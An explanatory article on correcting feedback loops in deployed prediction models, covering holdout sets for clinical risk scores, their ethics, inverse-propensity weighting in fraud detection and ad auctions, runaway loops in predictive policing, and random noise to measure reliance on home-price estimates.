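For a small random group, a holdout set recreates the conditions that existed before the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop the idea using the example of ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure) from an early scan. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors reserve it for the women most likely to need it.

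In a deliberately exaggerated example, high-risk patients have a 70% risk after naive retraining, compared with 60% if there were no score, because falsely reassured doctors give them less aspirin.

With a holdout set, the health service does this instead:

1. Shortly before an update is due, it picks some women at random.
2. Nobody calculates a score for them. Their doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist, and can still prescribe aspirin.
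3. Analysts record these women's features and outcomes.
4. The analysts fit the new score to these records alone.
5. Doctors use the new score for everyone except the next holdout set, which the service picks in the same way.

Patients are chosen at random to go without a score, so this holdout set resembles the rest of the population even in ways the records don't capture. A new score fitted to the holdout set estimates a patient's risk under ordinary care, which helps a doctor judge whether the patient needs extra care.

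A property website could do the same by hiding its estimates for randomly chosen homes and training its algorithm only on those homes' sales. Malik and Manzoor suggest this as the more conservative of two ways to correct the stated error.

### Why untreated patients are not a substitute

Training only on scored women who did not take aspirin would still bias the new score, because the old score influenced who took aspirin. Suppose 200 women have identical records, but half have a warning sign that only the doctor notices. Without aspirin, the risk is 40% for women with the sign and 10% for the others, and aspirin halves both risks.

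Suppose that without the score, doctors give aspirin to half of the women with the sign. Then 40 of the 200 women develop pre-eclampsia, a risk of 20% under ordinary care. If the score prompts doctors to treat every woman with the sign, the untreated women are those without it, and their risk is 10%. A score trained on these untreated women would give half the risk it should.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that if doctors followed the score exactly, there would be no untreated patients with high scores to learn from. They would accept data from one existing group, the patients of doctors who never use the score, provided that both the patients and the doctors are typical. That is a strong assumption, because doctors who decline a tool their colleagues use may not be typical.

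### Holdout sets against the alternatives

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues weigh the benefit of clean data against the harm to people who go without a prediction. They compare strategies by the number of adverse events beyond those that would occur if doctors knew everyone's exact risk under ordinary care.

| Strategy | What the next score learns from | How total cost grows with the number of patients, N |
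|---|---|---|
| Holdout set | Random patients without a score | As N^(2/3), if updates become more frequent as N grows |
| No update | Nothing new | At least in proportion to N |
| Naive retraining | Patients whose doctors saw a score | At least in proportion to N |
| Any other method with a lasting bias | Varies | At least in proportion to N |

The proof assumes that patients arrive at a steady average rate and that their risk under ordinary care drifts gradually and unpredictably. It also assumes that the squared error of a score fitted to n patients shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that harm is proportional to the squared error.

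The exponent comes from balancing three costs. Suppose a health service sees N patients a year, updates the score u times a year and withholds it from n patients each time. Ignoring constants, the yearly costs are:

- n × u for the patients who go without a score
- N/n for errors due to the limited size of the holdout set
- N/u for drift between updates

If n and u both equal N^(1/3), each of these losses equals N^(2/3). A service with a million patients a year would update the score 100 times and withhold it from 100 patients each time, or 10,000 in all. If the number of patients grew a thousandfold, each loss would grow only a hundredfold.

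Under the other strategies, the average loss per patient never falls below a fixed level. Without updates, drift makes the score wrong for everyone. With naive retraining, the proof shows that the loss per patient has a minimum over two consecutive periods taken together. If the current score is accurate, doctors use it to change many outcomes, and the next score is badly wrong because it is trained on those changed outcomes. If the current score is inaccurate, its errors already add to the loss in the current period.

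A hundred updates a year is unrealistic for pre-eclampsia, since the outcome of a pregnancy isn't known for months. If the interval between updates is fixed, drift makes the cost with a holdout set also grow in proportion to N, and the best holdout size grows as √N. The holdout set's remaining advantage is that its cost approaches that of an ideal method that could observe outcomes under ordinary care without withholding any predictions. The costs of the other strategies stay above that ideal by some constant factor, provided updates are frequent enough.

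The last row of the table covers only methods that remain biased however much data they have, so its claim is nearly true by definition. The stronger claim is that every practical alternative belongs in that row. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues support this by showing that the same scores and outcomes are compatible with many different values of the risk under ordinary care. Their argument is weaker where analysts also have detailed treatment records, though the researchers doubt that such records can capture how much a score influenced a doctor's decision.

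The advantage also shrinks when the assumptions fail. If risk doesn't drift, keeping the old score is best, although naive retraining still does harm. If the model has the wrong form, its error stops shrinking as the holdout set grows, and total cost rises in proportion to N. After a sudden change, such as a financial crisis, every existing score may be wrong, but a new score can be trained on a new holdout set.

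### How many cases to withhold

For a fixed update interval, a simple version of the problem has an exact answer. Let k be the cost of leaving one case without a prediction, and c/n the cost per case of using a model trained on n cases. If n of N cases go without a prediction, then:

total cost = kn + (c/n)(N − n)

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Multiplying out gives kn + cN/n − c, whose slope is k − cN/n². The slope is zero, and the cost lowest, at:

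n = √(cN/k)

With N = 100,000, k = 1 and c = 10, the best size is 1,000:

| Cases withheld | Cost to withheld cases | Cost of model error for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,990 | 2,490 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 490 | 2,490 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 10,090 |

Withholding predictions for 900 too few cases does as much harm as withholding them for 9,000 too many, so guessing high is safer, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise.

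The ratio c/k, here 10, is the number of training cases at which the model becomes no worse than having no prediction. The best size for the withheld group is the geometric mean of c/k and the population, so it grows more slowly than the population. With the same c and k, a hospital with 1,000 patients should withhold predictions from 100 of them, or 10%, while a national service with 10 million should withhold them from 10,000, or 0.1%. Small hospitals would do better to pool their data if their patients and practices are similar enough.

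The formula assumes that a model with enough data becomes perfect. Real models improve quickly at first and then level off, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues fit a curve with a floor to the model's performance. Analysts can estimate k from patients treated before the score existed, and they can estimate the curve by refitting the model to smaller and smaller samples of clean data.

The hard part of the calculation is converting the model's error into harm to patients. This could be measured directly by giving some patients scores built from deliberately small samples and seeing how they fare. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this approach "ethically tenuous and expensive" and suggest expert opinion as one substitute. *OptHoldoutSize*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, provides software for the calculation.

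Checking a model takes far fewer cases than training one. A property website could keep its algorithm and hide some estimates only to measure the true error. If errors follow a bell curve, 200 sales with hidden estimates would measure the typical error with a standard error of about 5%, enough to detect the 15% understatement implied by Malik and Manzoor's measure of reliance. Home-price errors probably include more extreme misses than a bell curve does, which could raise the number needed to perhaps 1,000. Either number is a tiny fraction of the homes for which Zillow publishes estimates.

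### An estimate for pre-eclampsia

The 2023 preprint by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues gives a realistic example of a region of 5 million people that has about 80,000 pregnancies a year and updates ASPRE every five years. Each cycle therefore involves about 400,000 women. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk, whether or not they have the score.

The best holdout size is estimated at 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gives 13,313. The choice between them hardly affects the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years, which is 8,172 by the first method and 8,164 by the second. The version published in 2025 recommends "around 10,000".

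The preprint's figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm to women in the holdout set. If no woman had a score, there would be about 8,800 or 9,400 cases, depending on which of the preprint's two values for the baseline risk is right. The score prevents roughly 600 to 1,200 cases over five years. Going without it would add 0.16 to 0.32 percentage points to each woman's risk, or about 17 to 32 extra cases among the 10,271 women in the holdout set. The preprint doesn't estimate how many cases using a holdout set would prevent compared with keeping the old score, which is the more relevant comparison for a service that already has one.

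These numbers are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to work out how the score improves with sample size. The preprint also describes aspirin's effect inconsistently, as a reduction *to* 63% of the untreated risk in the text but *by* 63% in the formula. The researchers acknowledge that some women in the original data may have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried, in which case the first ASPRE score was already too low for women like them.

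### When predictions leak into the holdout set

Hiding a prediction doesn't always remove its influence. Malik and Manzoor point out that a buyer who finds no estimate for a home may look up the estimates for similar homes nearby. Suppose people give a visible estimate 15% of the weight in their valuations, and a hidden estimate still has 5% of the weight because people see the estimates for similar homes. By the formula in the previous section, the measured error would be 15% too low for visible homes and 5% too low for hidden ones. A platform that compared the two groups would estimate reliance at about 10.5% and correct only part of the problem.

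After a few years of using a score, doctors may also learn which patients it rates highly and treat unscored patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues see little problem with this because, if the habit lasts, it has become part of ordinary care, which is what the score should measure. That argument works for medicine, where the doctors may have learned something true, but not for house prices, because the information that leaks from neighbouring estimates includes the algorithm's errors.

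One remedy is cluster randomisation, which withholds predictions from whole groups, such as neighbourhoods, hospitals or the patients of particular doctors. Each case is then less informative because members of a group resemble one another. If outcomes within a neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.05, the usual formula for estimating an average implies that 1,000 homes in neighbourhoods of 100 give only about as much information as 168 homes chosen individually. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) note in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that nobody has yet worked out precisely how the sizes required under cluster and individual randomisation compare when the aim is to retrain a clinical model.

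Clusters don't stop people from noticing that a prediction is missing. Malik and Manzoor warn that home buyers may not believe a website has hidden an estimate at random. Buyers would have some reason for doubt, since the estimates that Zillow already removes are not a random selection. A doctor who sees a blank instead of a score might examine the patient more carefully than usual. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that in some settings holdout patients could receive a score based only on expert opinion, without the doctor knowing which kind of score it is. That would hide the missing prediction, but it would give doctors a score based on less information than they believe.

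### Rare groups

A holdout set that is large enough overall can still be too small for a minority group. In the ASPRE example, about 240 of the 10,271 women would develop pre-eclampsia. If a group makes up 1% of the population and has average risk, the holdout set would contain about 103 of its members, and two or three of them would develop the condition. Anyone fitting the new score would have to assume that risk factors affect this group much as they affect everyone else.

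The service could withhold scores from a larger share of the group and adjust for this in the analysis. But even if none of the group's 4,000 women received a score for five years, only about 90 cases would occur. The group would bear far more of the burden than anyone else and still supply limited data.

### Why sellers who opt out are not a holdout set

Cases in which people voluntarily hide information might provide clean data without anyone having to withhold predictions. In the United States, estate agents share listings through local databases called multiple listing services (MLSs), and the National Association of Realtors (NAR), a trade body, writes model rules for them. NAR's *summary of 2025 MLS changes* says that in 2026 a seller can hide a listing from other agents in the database altogether or, where the local service permits it, delay its appearance on public websites.

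Neither option necessarily hides an automated estimate, because Zillow also publishes estimates for homes that are not for sale. NAR's rules for agents' websites probably give sellers the right to have the estimate beside a listing removed, though the summary does not include that right.

If sellers can switch off an estimate, those who do so will not be typical, because sellers have more reason to hide a low estimate than a high one. Suppose an algorithm values 1,000 homes, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, so that it is right on average. If sellers hide 10% of the low estimates and 2% of the high ones, the 60 hidden homes will consist of 50 with low estimates and 10 with high ones. The estimates for these 60 homes are about $13,000 too low on average, and a platform that corrected all its estimates by that amount would make them worse.

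Private listings also reach fewer buyers, which can change the sale price whether or not an estimate is visible. Random selection avoids both problems, because neither a home's price nor the seller's opinion of the estimate affects whether the platform hides it.

### Is it fair to withhold a useful prediction?

People in a holdout set go without predictions for the benefit of others. Women in an ASPRE holdout set would finish their pregnancies before doctors began using the score based on their outcomes. A holdout set of 10,271 women is only 2.6% of the women in a five-year cycle, but if the service withheld scores only in the final year, to keep the data recent, about 13% of the women pregnant that year would go without a score.

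Chislett and colleagues argue that this sacrifice can be justified, mainly because the alternatives also harm people. A health service can let the score become less accurate, retrain it naively or use a holdout set, and each choice conflicts with some principle of medical ethics. A holdout set limits the harm to a small group, whereas a bad score affects everyone. Patients in the holdout set also keep access to every treatment, and their doctors can still use their judgement.

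The comparison with clinical trials only partly supports the case for holdout sets. Doctors usually justify randomising patients by saying that they don't know which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Chislett and colleagues concede that holdout sets rarely meet it. If the score helps patients, those without it are at a disadvantage, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use it.

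The benefit of a score is often uncertain. It may have helped when it was new and then drifted for years. Balcarcel and colleagues observe that few prognostic models for intensive care have improved patients' outcomes, despite extensive research. When the benefit is in doubt, withholding the score from a randomly chosen group is also a good way to find out whether it works.

How much a patient could lose matters more than any general rule. Chislett and colleagues compare two real models:

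- SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners can see the scores, which are one consideration among many, and a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be acceptable here.
- The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may need to act at once. Chislett and colleagues say that a holdout set here would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", even with consent.

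A badly retrained sepsis model would also be more dangerous than a badly retrained SPARRA, so holdout sets are hardest to justify where clean data would be most valuable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept this and write that if leaving even one patient without a score is intolerable, the health service must make do with a worse score.

#### Consent and unequal burdens

Asking patients for permission to withhold their scores would respect their choices but bias the sample, because volunteers differ from other people. Chislett and colleagues note that UK law doesn't necessarily require consent to train a model on health records, and that doctors don't need it to use a model in a patient's care. Withholding a score is ethically different, because it may work against the patient's interests. Patients who don't know about the holdout set might reasonably expect their doctor to use every available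 tool, and might lose trust in the health service if they found out.

Chislett and colleagues nevertheless think there is a case for withholding scores without consent if the predicted outcome isn't immediately serious and the patients aren't especially vulnerable. They want patients and clinicians to have a say in the design first. A service could also announce the scheme publicly and let people opt out of having their scores withheld. That would make the holdout set slightly less random, but the bias would be small if few people opted out.

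The method of selection determines who bears the burden of withheld predictions. Simple random selection doesn't systematically favour or harm any group. With cluster randomisation, everyone at the same hospital gets the same standard of care, but that standard depends on where a patient lives. A voluntary scheme places the burden on those most willing to help or least able to refuse, and a score built from their data may be less accurate for everyone else.

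The burden could be unequal in housing as well. In the Pittsburgh study, people in poor neighbourhoods gained most from the Zestimate, so hiding it at random would probably cost them the most. But the loss would be financial, and a platform could compensate them.

#### Ways to reduce the harm

Keeping the holdout set small is the most straightforward protection. In the ASPRE example, the expected harm is 17 to 32 extra cases over five years. In larger populations, the best holdout size is a smaller share of the population. Keeping the set small doesn't reduce the risk to any individual in it.

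Rotating the holdout set prevents the same people from repeatedly going without a score. ASPRE needs little rotation, because doctors generally use the score only once per pregnancy. For a score like SPARRA, which covers many of the same people month after month, the service could exempt anyone who had been in an earlier holdout set. But people who have just entered the set may still benefit from care that earlier scores prompted, so their outcomes may partly reflect those scores. A permanent holdout set would give cleaner data but put all the burden on the same people.

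Stopping rules, which are common in clinical trials, would end the withholding if unscored patients fared much worse than expected, but they can't protect against the expected harm. Chance typically moves the number of pre-eclampsia cases in a holdout set of 10,271 up or down by about 15, so an excess of 17 to 32 would be hard to recognise while the women were still pregnant. A rule that ended the withholding at any excess would often do so because of chance, and would leave too little data for the update. A sensible rule would set a higher limit in advance, to catch harm that nobody had foreseen.

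Introducing a model in stages avoids taking a score away from anyone. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a model that predicts emergency admissions into general practice this way. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, practices start using the model in random order until all of them have it. Practices still waiting provide cases unexposed to the model, and the only disadvantage for their patients is a delay, which they might also have faced in an ordinary rollout.

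Staggering the rollout gives clean data only once. By the time the score needs an update, every practice is using it, so doctors waiting for the new version would still see the old one. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials that randomly assign hospitals or wards to work with or without a model can take years, during which patients and treatments may change enough to make the model outdated.

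### Does any health system use one?

Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that holdout sets were "not yet standard". Neither they nor Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues name a health system that retrains a score using holdout sets. The Welsh trial comes close, but it was designed to measure the effects of introducing a model, not to collect data for the next version. In their own applied work, some of the researchers who proposed holdout sets instead combined an existing score with a refitted one, keeping the higher score for each patient.

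## What can be learned by randomising a few decisions?

A holdout set consists of cases decided without the model. A payment company or bank whose main problem is selective labels does not need to go that far, because it lacks outcomes only for the cases it refuses. It can keep using the model on every case and accept a random few that it would otherwise refuse, to see how they turn out. Deliberately making some decisions against the model's recommendation, to learn their outcomes, is called exploration.

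The random choice has to follow known odds. A decision's propensity is the chance that the system makes it in a particular case. If a company gives each payment its model would block a one-in-twenty chance of going through, the decision to let that payment through has a propensity of 5%.

### Counting one payment as twenty

Suppose a fraud model marks 10,000 payments for blocking in a month. The company picks 500 at random and lets them through. Over the following weeks, 300 prove fraudulent and 200 legitimate. Each of the 500 represents 20 marked payments, so the company estimates that its model marked 200 × 20, or 4,000, legitimate payments.

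Another random sample of 500 payments would have contained a slightly different number of legitimate ones. The standard error of the legitimate share is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, which is about 220 payments out of 10,000.

Statisticians call this method inverse-propensity weighting, because each observed case counts as one divided by its propensity:

estimated total = sum of (outcome / propensity) over the cases let through

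A payment with a 5% propensity has a 5% chance of counting 20 times and otherwise adds nothing to the total, so on average it counts once. This is true whether the fraud model is good or bad, and requires no theory of how fraudsters behave. But every payment must have some chance of going through. If the company blocks every payment above $5,000, no weighting can recover the outcomes of those payments.

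Exploring less saves money and makes the estimate worse:

| Share of marked payments let through | Payments let through | Fraudulent ones among them | Standard error of the estimate of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 155 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 219 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 490 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 1,549 |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many payments and lets through four times as much fraud. At a rate of 0.1%, the company could say only that probably between 1,000 and 7,000 payments were wrongly marked.

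The company can also use the same 500 payments to estimate how much fraud the model catches. They imply that about 6,000 of the marked payments were fraudulent. If cardholders dispute another 1,000 that the model never marked, the model catches about 6,000 out of 7,000 frauds, or 86%. Without exploration, the company could count only the frauds it had missed, so it could not estimate this share.

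To retrain the model, the company gives each of the 500 payments a weight of 20 and each unmarked payment a weight of 1, and leaves out the blocked ones. On average, the weighted records then have the same mix of payments as they would if the company had blocked nothing.

### Fraud detection at Stripe

The payment company Stripe uses this method, as its manager Michael Manapat explained in the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Manapat describes a company that starts blocking every payment with a fraud score above 50. A year later it retrains the model on newer records, with the same features and algorithm, and the new model does much worse in tests. The old model had been blocking the payments needed to train the new one. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat doesn't think this explains so large a drop.

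Stripe lowers the propensity, the probability that it lets a payment through, as the payment's score rises. A payment that scores just above the cut-off could easily be legitimate, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and teaches the company little. Stripe records each payment's propensity at the time of the decision because analysts need the exact figure for the weights. Manapat did not give the real rates, but said they fall much less steeply than the curve on the slide.

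A steep curve can make the estimates unreliable. When Stripe first tracked its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped about. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of going through counts 10,000 times if it does, so the figures change sharply when it enters the window and again when it leaves. In the example above, one such payment that proved legitimate would raise the estimate from 4,000 to 14,000.

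Repeated attempts cause another problem because they are not independent evidence. A thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends making one random choice for the whole checkout session.

Once a company has records of randomised decisions, it can use them to test any number of new models and cut-offs. An ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to one of two versions, compares only those two.

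A large share of the payments a fraud detector blocks can be legitimate, even when its error rate is low. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's detector, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked payments. If Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would still be legitimate. Nobody can calculate this share from blocked payments alone, because they have no outcome to show which were fraudulent.

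### Estimating the effect of a rule nobody used

Randomised records can also show what would have happened under a different rule. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) demonstrated this on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing scores each advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click, and shows it above the search results only if the score exceeds a minimum, called the reserve.

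The researchers multiplied the reserve by a new random number on every page for part of Bing's traffic. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment covered 22 million result pages in five weeks.

To estimate the effect of another rule, the researchers weighted each page by how much more likely its multiplier would have been under that rule. Take a rule that lowers the reserve by 18% on average and keeps the same random spread. A page with a multiplier of 0.6 then counts about 2.2 times, and a page with a multiplier of 1.2 counts about half. (The fraud example is a special case, in which the alternative rule lets every payment through.)

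The researchers checked their estimates against an equal share of traffic on which they had run Bing with reserves about 18% lower. The measured numbers of advertisements and clicks per page, and the revenue per page, closely matched the estimates. Compared with another share of traffic that had no randomisation, randomising slightly increased the number of advertisements above the search results but made no statistically significant difference to clicks or revenue.

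The estimates quickly became uncertain for reserves outside the range the multipliers had covered. Bottou and colleagues reduced this uncertainty in two ways. First, they discarded the few pages with the largest weights and calculated how much bias this could cause. Second, they weighted each page by the probability of its advertisements, which made the margins of error much narrower. This was possible because people respond to the advertisements on the page, not to the reserve behind them, and many different multipliers would have produced the same page.

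This experiment measured immediate clicks. It randomised pages instead of people, so each user saw a mixture of high and low reserves. Bottou and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant advertisements can train users to ignore them all, but this effect would appear only after months of showing the same people more advertisements.

### Videos and loans

A video site has the same problem as Bing but with far more options, since it learns whether people like a video only by showing it to them. If it filled 1% of its slots with random choices from a catalogue of a million, each video would have a propensity of one in 100 million in any slot, so a single viewing would have a weight of 100 million. The site would do better to choose at random from a shortlist, or to randomise a few settings as Bing did. Bottou and colleagues note that every additional setting requires more data. With a shortlist,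 the site would still learn nothing about the videos that never make it, because their propensity is zero.

The exploration rate can change over time. Algorithms for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines, try uncertain options more often and drop those that have clearly failed. Developers could treat whole models as the options to find the performatively optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that such a developer learns more from each attempt than a gambler does, because deploying a model reveals all the data it brings about, not just a single payoff.

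For a lender, exploration means granting some loans below the usual cut-off. This would solve the problem in the example by Valdrighi and colleagues, where retraining excludes nine in ten good borrowers. If the lender accepted 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and counted each one 100 times, both groups would repay in full in the weighted records, and the lender would offer everyone a loan under the next model.

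Manapat's approach would concentrate the random approvals on applicants just below the cut-off, which saves money if the scores are roughly right. But a model that gives a whole group scores that are far too low may place its members so far below the cut-off that the lender would almost never approve them. The lender would then correct small errors near the cut-off and miss the largest one. Giving every applicant a small minimum chance of approval guards against this, but makes some of the weights large.

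Exploring is also slower and more expensive in lending than in card payments. Manapat allows about 60 days for cardholders to dispute a payment, whereas a loan can take years to fail. Exploration also supplies only missing outcomes. A borrower accepted at random may still default because the model's prediction led to a high interest rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting the risk of default at each interest rate, but the lender would have to randomise some interest rates as well to learn those risks reliably.

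### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Some police departments use software to forecast where crime will occur and send patrols there. The officers record the crimes they discover, and those records feed the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with one officer and two neighbourhoods. The model uses an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

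If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the officer never finds this out. The split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and early luck. If a visit reveals a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the officer eventually visits only the second. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would split the visits 48% to 52%.

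The runaway can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the second neighbourhood typically receives two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 recorded crimes, or nearly three million visits. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. They paired the neighbourhood that had the most recorded drug crime with the one that had the second most, and then with one chosen at random. The top neighbourhood should have received 57% of patrols in the first pairing and 61% in the second. In both pairings, the share the urn assigned to it moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

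#### Discarding records in proportion to patrols

The correction discards a larger share of the records from places that receive more patrols. Suppose crime is equally common in two neighbourhoods but 90% of patrols go to the first. Officers will record nine times as many crimes there. If the department randomly discards 90% of the first neighbourhood's records and 10% of the second's, equal numbers remain, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. If the second neighbourhood has 10% more crime than the first, it will have 10% more records left.

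Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a variant of inverse-propensity weighting. It keeps only 18% of the records in this example, but the department can apply it without changing the forecasting software. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn settled close to the right division of patrols. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, in 300 runs of one year each. Its forecasts varied wildly without the correction, but with it they fluctuated around the right values, though they remained noisy.

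Crimes that residents report do not depend on where officers go, so they weaken the loop. If the urn weights these reports and officers' discoveries equally, the paper's formula gives the Oakland neighbourhood about 60% and 66% of patrols, only three to five percentage points too high. Complete runaway therefore requires software that learns almost entirely from what patrols discover. The simulated PredPol appeared less robust than the urn, and Ensign and colleagues still saw signs of runaway feedback when they included residents' reports.

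The correction assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate. If officers search more people per visit in one neighbourhood, they will find more crime there, and the corrected software will treat this difference as a difference in the crime rate. The model also fixes the crime rate in advance, so it ignores any deterrent effect of patrols.

The simulation also assumes that the officer chooses a neighbourhood at random, with known odds, but Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol's users as sending officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. A department that followed this rule strictly would give every other area a propensity, or chance of being patrolled, of zero, and discarding records could not make up for the missing patrols. The department would first have to randomise some patrols. With hundreds of areas instead of two, many propensities would be tiny.

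### Adding noise to a prediction

Randomising decisions lets a developer learn their outcomes, but not how strongly a published number influences people. The developer can measure that influence by making small random changes to the number.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. People click more on news, so the model uses frequent clicks as a sign that a result is news. When the search engine features a result that looks like news, the result attracts more clicks, and the model then gives it a higher probability of being news. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without feedback, so their similarity is not evidence of feedback.

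Suppose instead that the search engine adds a random number to each prediction before using it. This noise is unrelated to anything about the result. If tomorrow's predictions are higher where today's noise was positive, the published predictions must have caused the difference. In the simplest case:

tomorrow's prediction = prediction without feedback + β × today's published prediction

Regressing tomorrow's predictions on the noise added to today's gives a slope that estimates β, the strength of the feedback. The standard error of this estimate is s / (σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the natural variation in tomorrow's predictions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of predictions. If s is 0.5, σ is 0.25 and n is 100,000, the standard error is about 0.006. Wager and colleagues extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold.

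A developer could also measure feedback by switching the model off for some cases. Wager and colleagues prefer adding random noise to its predictions, because large systems contain many models that depend on one another, and it may be unclear how the others should run when one is switched off. Adding noise also detects feedback through routes that nobody had thought of.

Their pilot study used a real search-engine model but no live users. They took about 100,000 historical records, fitted the model to half of them and added artificial feedback to the other half. The method recovered the rough shape of the feedback, even though they had deliberately made it more complicated than the method assumes.

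More noise gives a better measurement but worse predictions, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) observes. Wager and colleagues leave the best amount of noise as an open question, but their formulas answer it in the simplest case. Let M be the average squared prediction. Ignoring the feedback costs a squared error of β²M. Measuring and subtracting it costs:

s²M / (nσ²) + σ²

The first term comes from the imprecise estimate of β, and the second from the noise itself. Their sum reaches its minimum, 2s√(M/n), when σ² = s√(M/n). If s = 0.5, M = 1 and there are 100,000 predictions, the best noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, and correcting the feedback is worthwhile only if β is larger than about 0.056.

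Noise also avoids the main weakness of Hardt's method, which fails if the world changes between retrainings. Such changes affect cases with positive and negative noise alike, so comparing them is still fair. In the first section's example, the patients' score settled at 30% although their untreated risk was 50%. If a hospital randomly raised or lowered the score by 5 points for 10,000 of these patients, it would estimate the feedback at −0.67, with a standard error of about 0.09. It could then work out the untreated risk to within about 3 points. But this calculation, unlike a holdout set, relies on the assumption that doctors would respond to having no score as they respond to a slightly lower one.

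### Why a house price is harder to randomise than a search result

Malik and Manzoor propose adding small random errors to some automated home-price estimates to measure reliance. If adding 2% to estimates raises sale prices by 0.3% on average, reliance is 15%. The platform could then correct the error it reports.

The experiment would need many sales, because prices vary for other reasons. The median error of 6.9% that Zillow claimed for homes not on the market corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10%, if errors follow a bell curve. The table shows how many sales would measure reliance with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and what this would mean for a $400,000 home if reliance is 15%:

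| Random change to the estimate | Change in dollars | Expected effect on the sale price | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down 1% | $4,000 | $600 | 111,000 |
| Up or down 2% | $8,000 | $1,200 | 28,000 |
| Up or down 5% | $20,000 | $3,000 | 4,400 |

Larger changes require far fewer sales, so they shift less money in total between buyers and sellers, about $13 million in the last row compared with $67 million in the first. But each affected household can gain or lose more.

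Search engines and shopping sites run experiments of this kind all the time. If a search engine moves a useful result down one place, the user loses a few seconds, and over hundreds of searches the gains and losses roughly cancel. But a family may sell only one home in a decade, so it has no later sales to offset a loss, even though gains and losses cancel across the market. Cheaper homes would also be affected more. At the levels of reliance that Malik and Manzoor measured, a 2% error would move the price of the cheapest homes by about 1% and that of expensive ones by about 0.2%.

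Randomising home-price estimates is also harder to justify as honest than randomising the order of search results, which nobody expects to be exact. The platform would be publishing a figure for someone's property that it knew to be wrong. It could hardly warn the people affected, because they might then trust the estimate less, which would change the reliance the experiment was meant to measure. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that public scrutiny of the housing market may rule the experiment out.

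Random rounding might be easier to defend. A platform could announce that it rounds every estimate at random to one of the two nearest multiples of $10,000. An estimate of $404,000 would appear as $400,000 with a 60% chance and as $410,000 with a 40% chance, so the displayed figure would still average $404,000. For homes worth around $400,000, this adds about as much noise as the 1% change in the table. The platform could disclose the method without telling anyone which way it had rounded their home's estimate.

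## Can the loop be corrected from records that already exist?

Withholding or randomising predictions has a cost, so a firm with years of records may hope to correct its model from those instead. The difficulty is that a model usually gives identical cases identical predictions. Suppose a website values homes by floor area alone, at $4,400 per square metre. People privately value homes at p dollars per square metre and give the website's estimate a weight of α, their reliance:

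sale price = (1 − α) × p × area + α × estimate

estimate = 4,400 × area

In the records, homes sell for $4,100 per square metre. Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − α) × p + 4,400α = 4,100, which is one equation with two unknowns. The price p could be $4,100 if nobody looks at the estimate, $3,800 if reliance is 0.5, or $3,200 if reliance is 0.75. Recording a million more sales would make the $4,100 figure more precise but would not show which of these is right.

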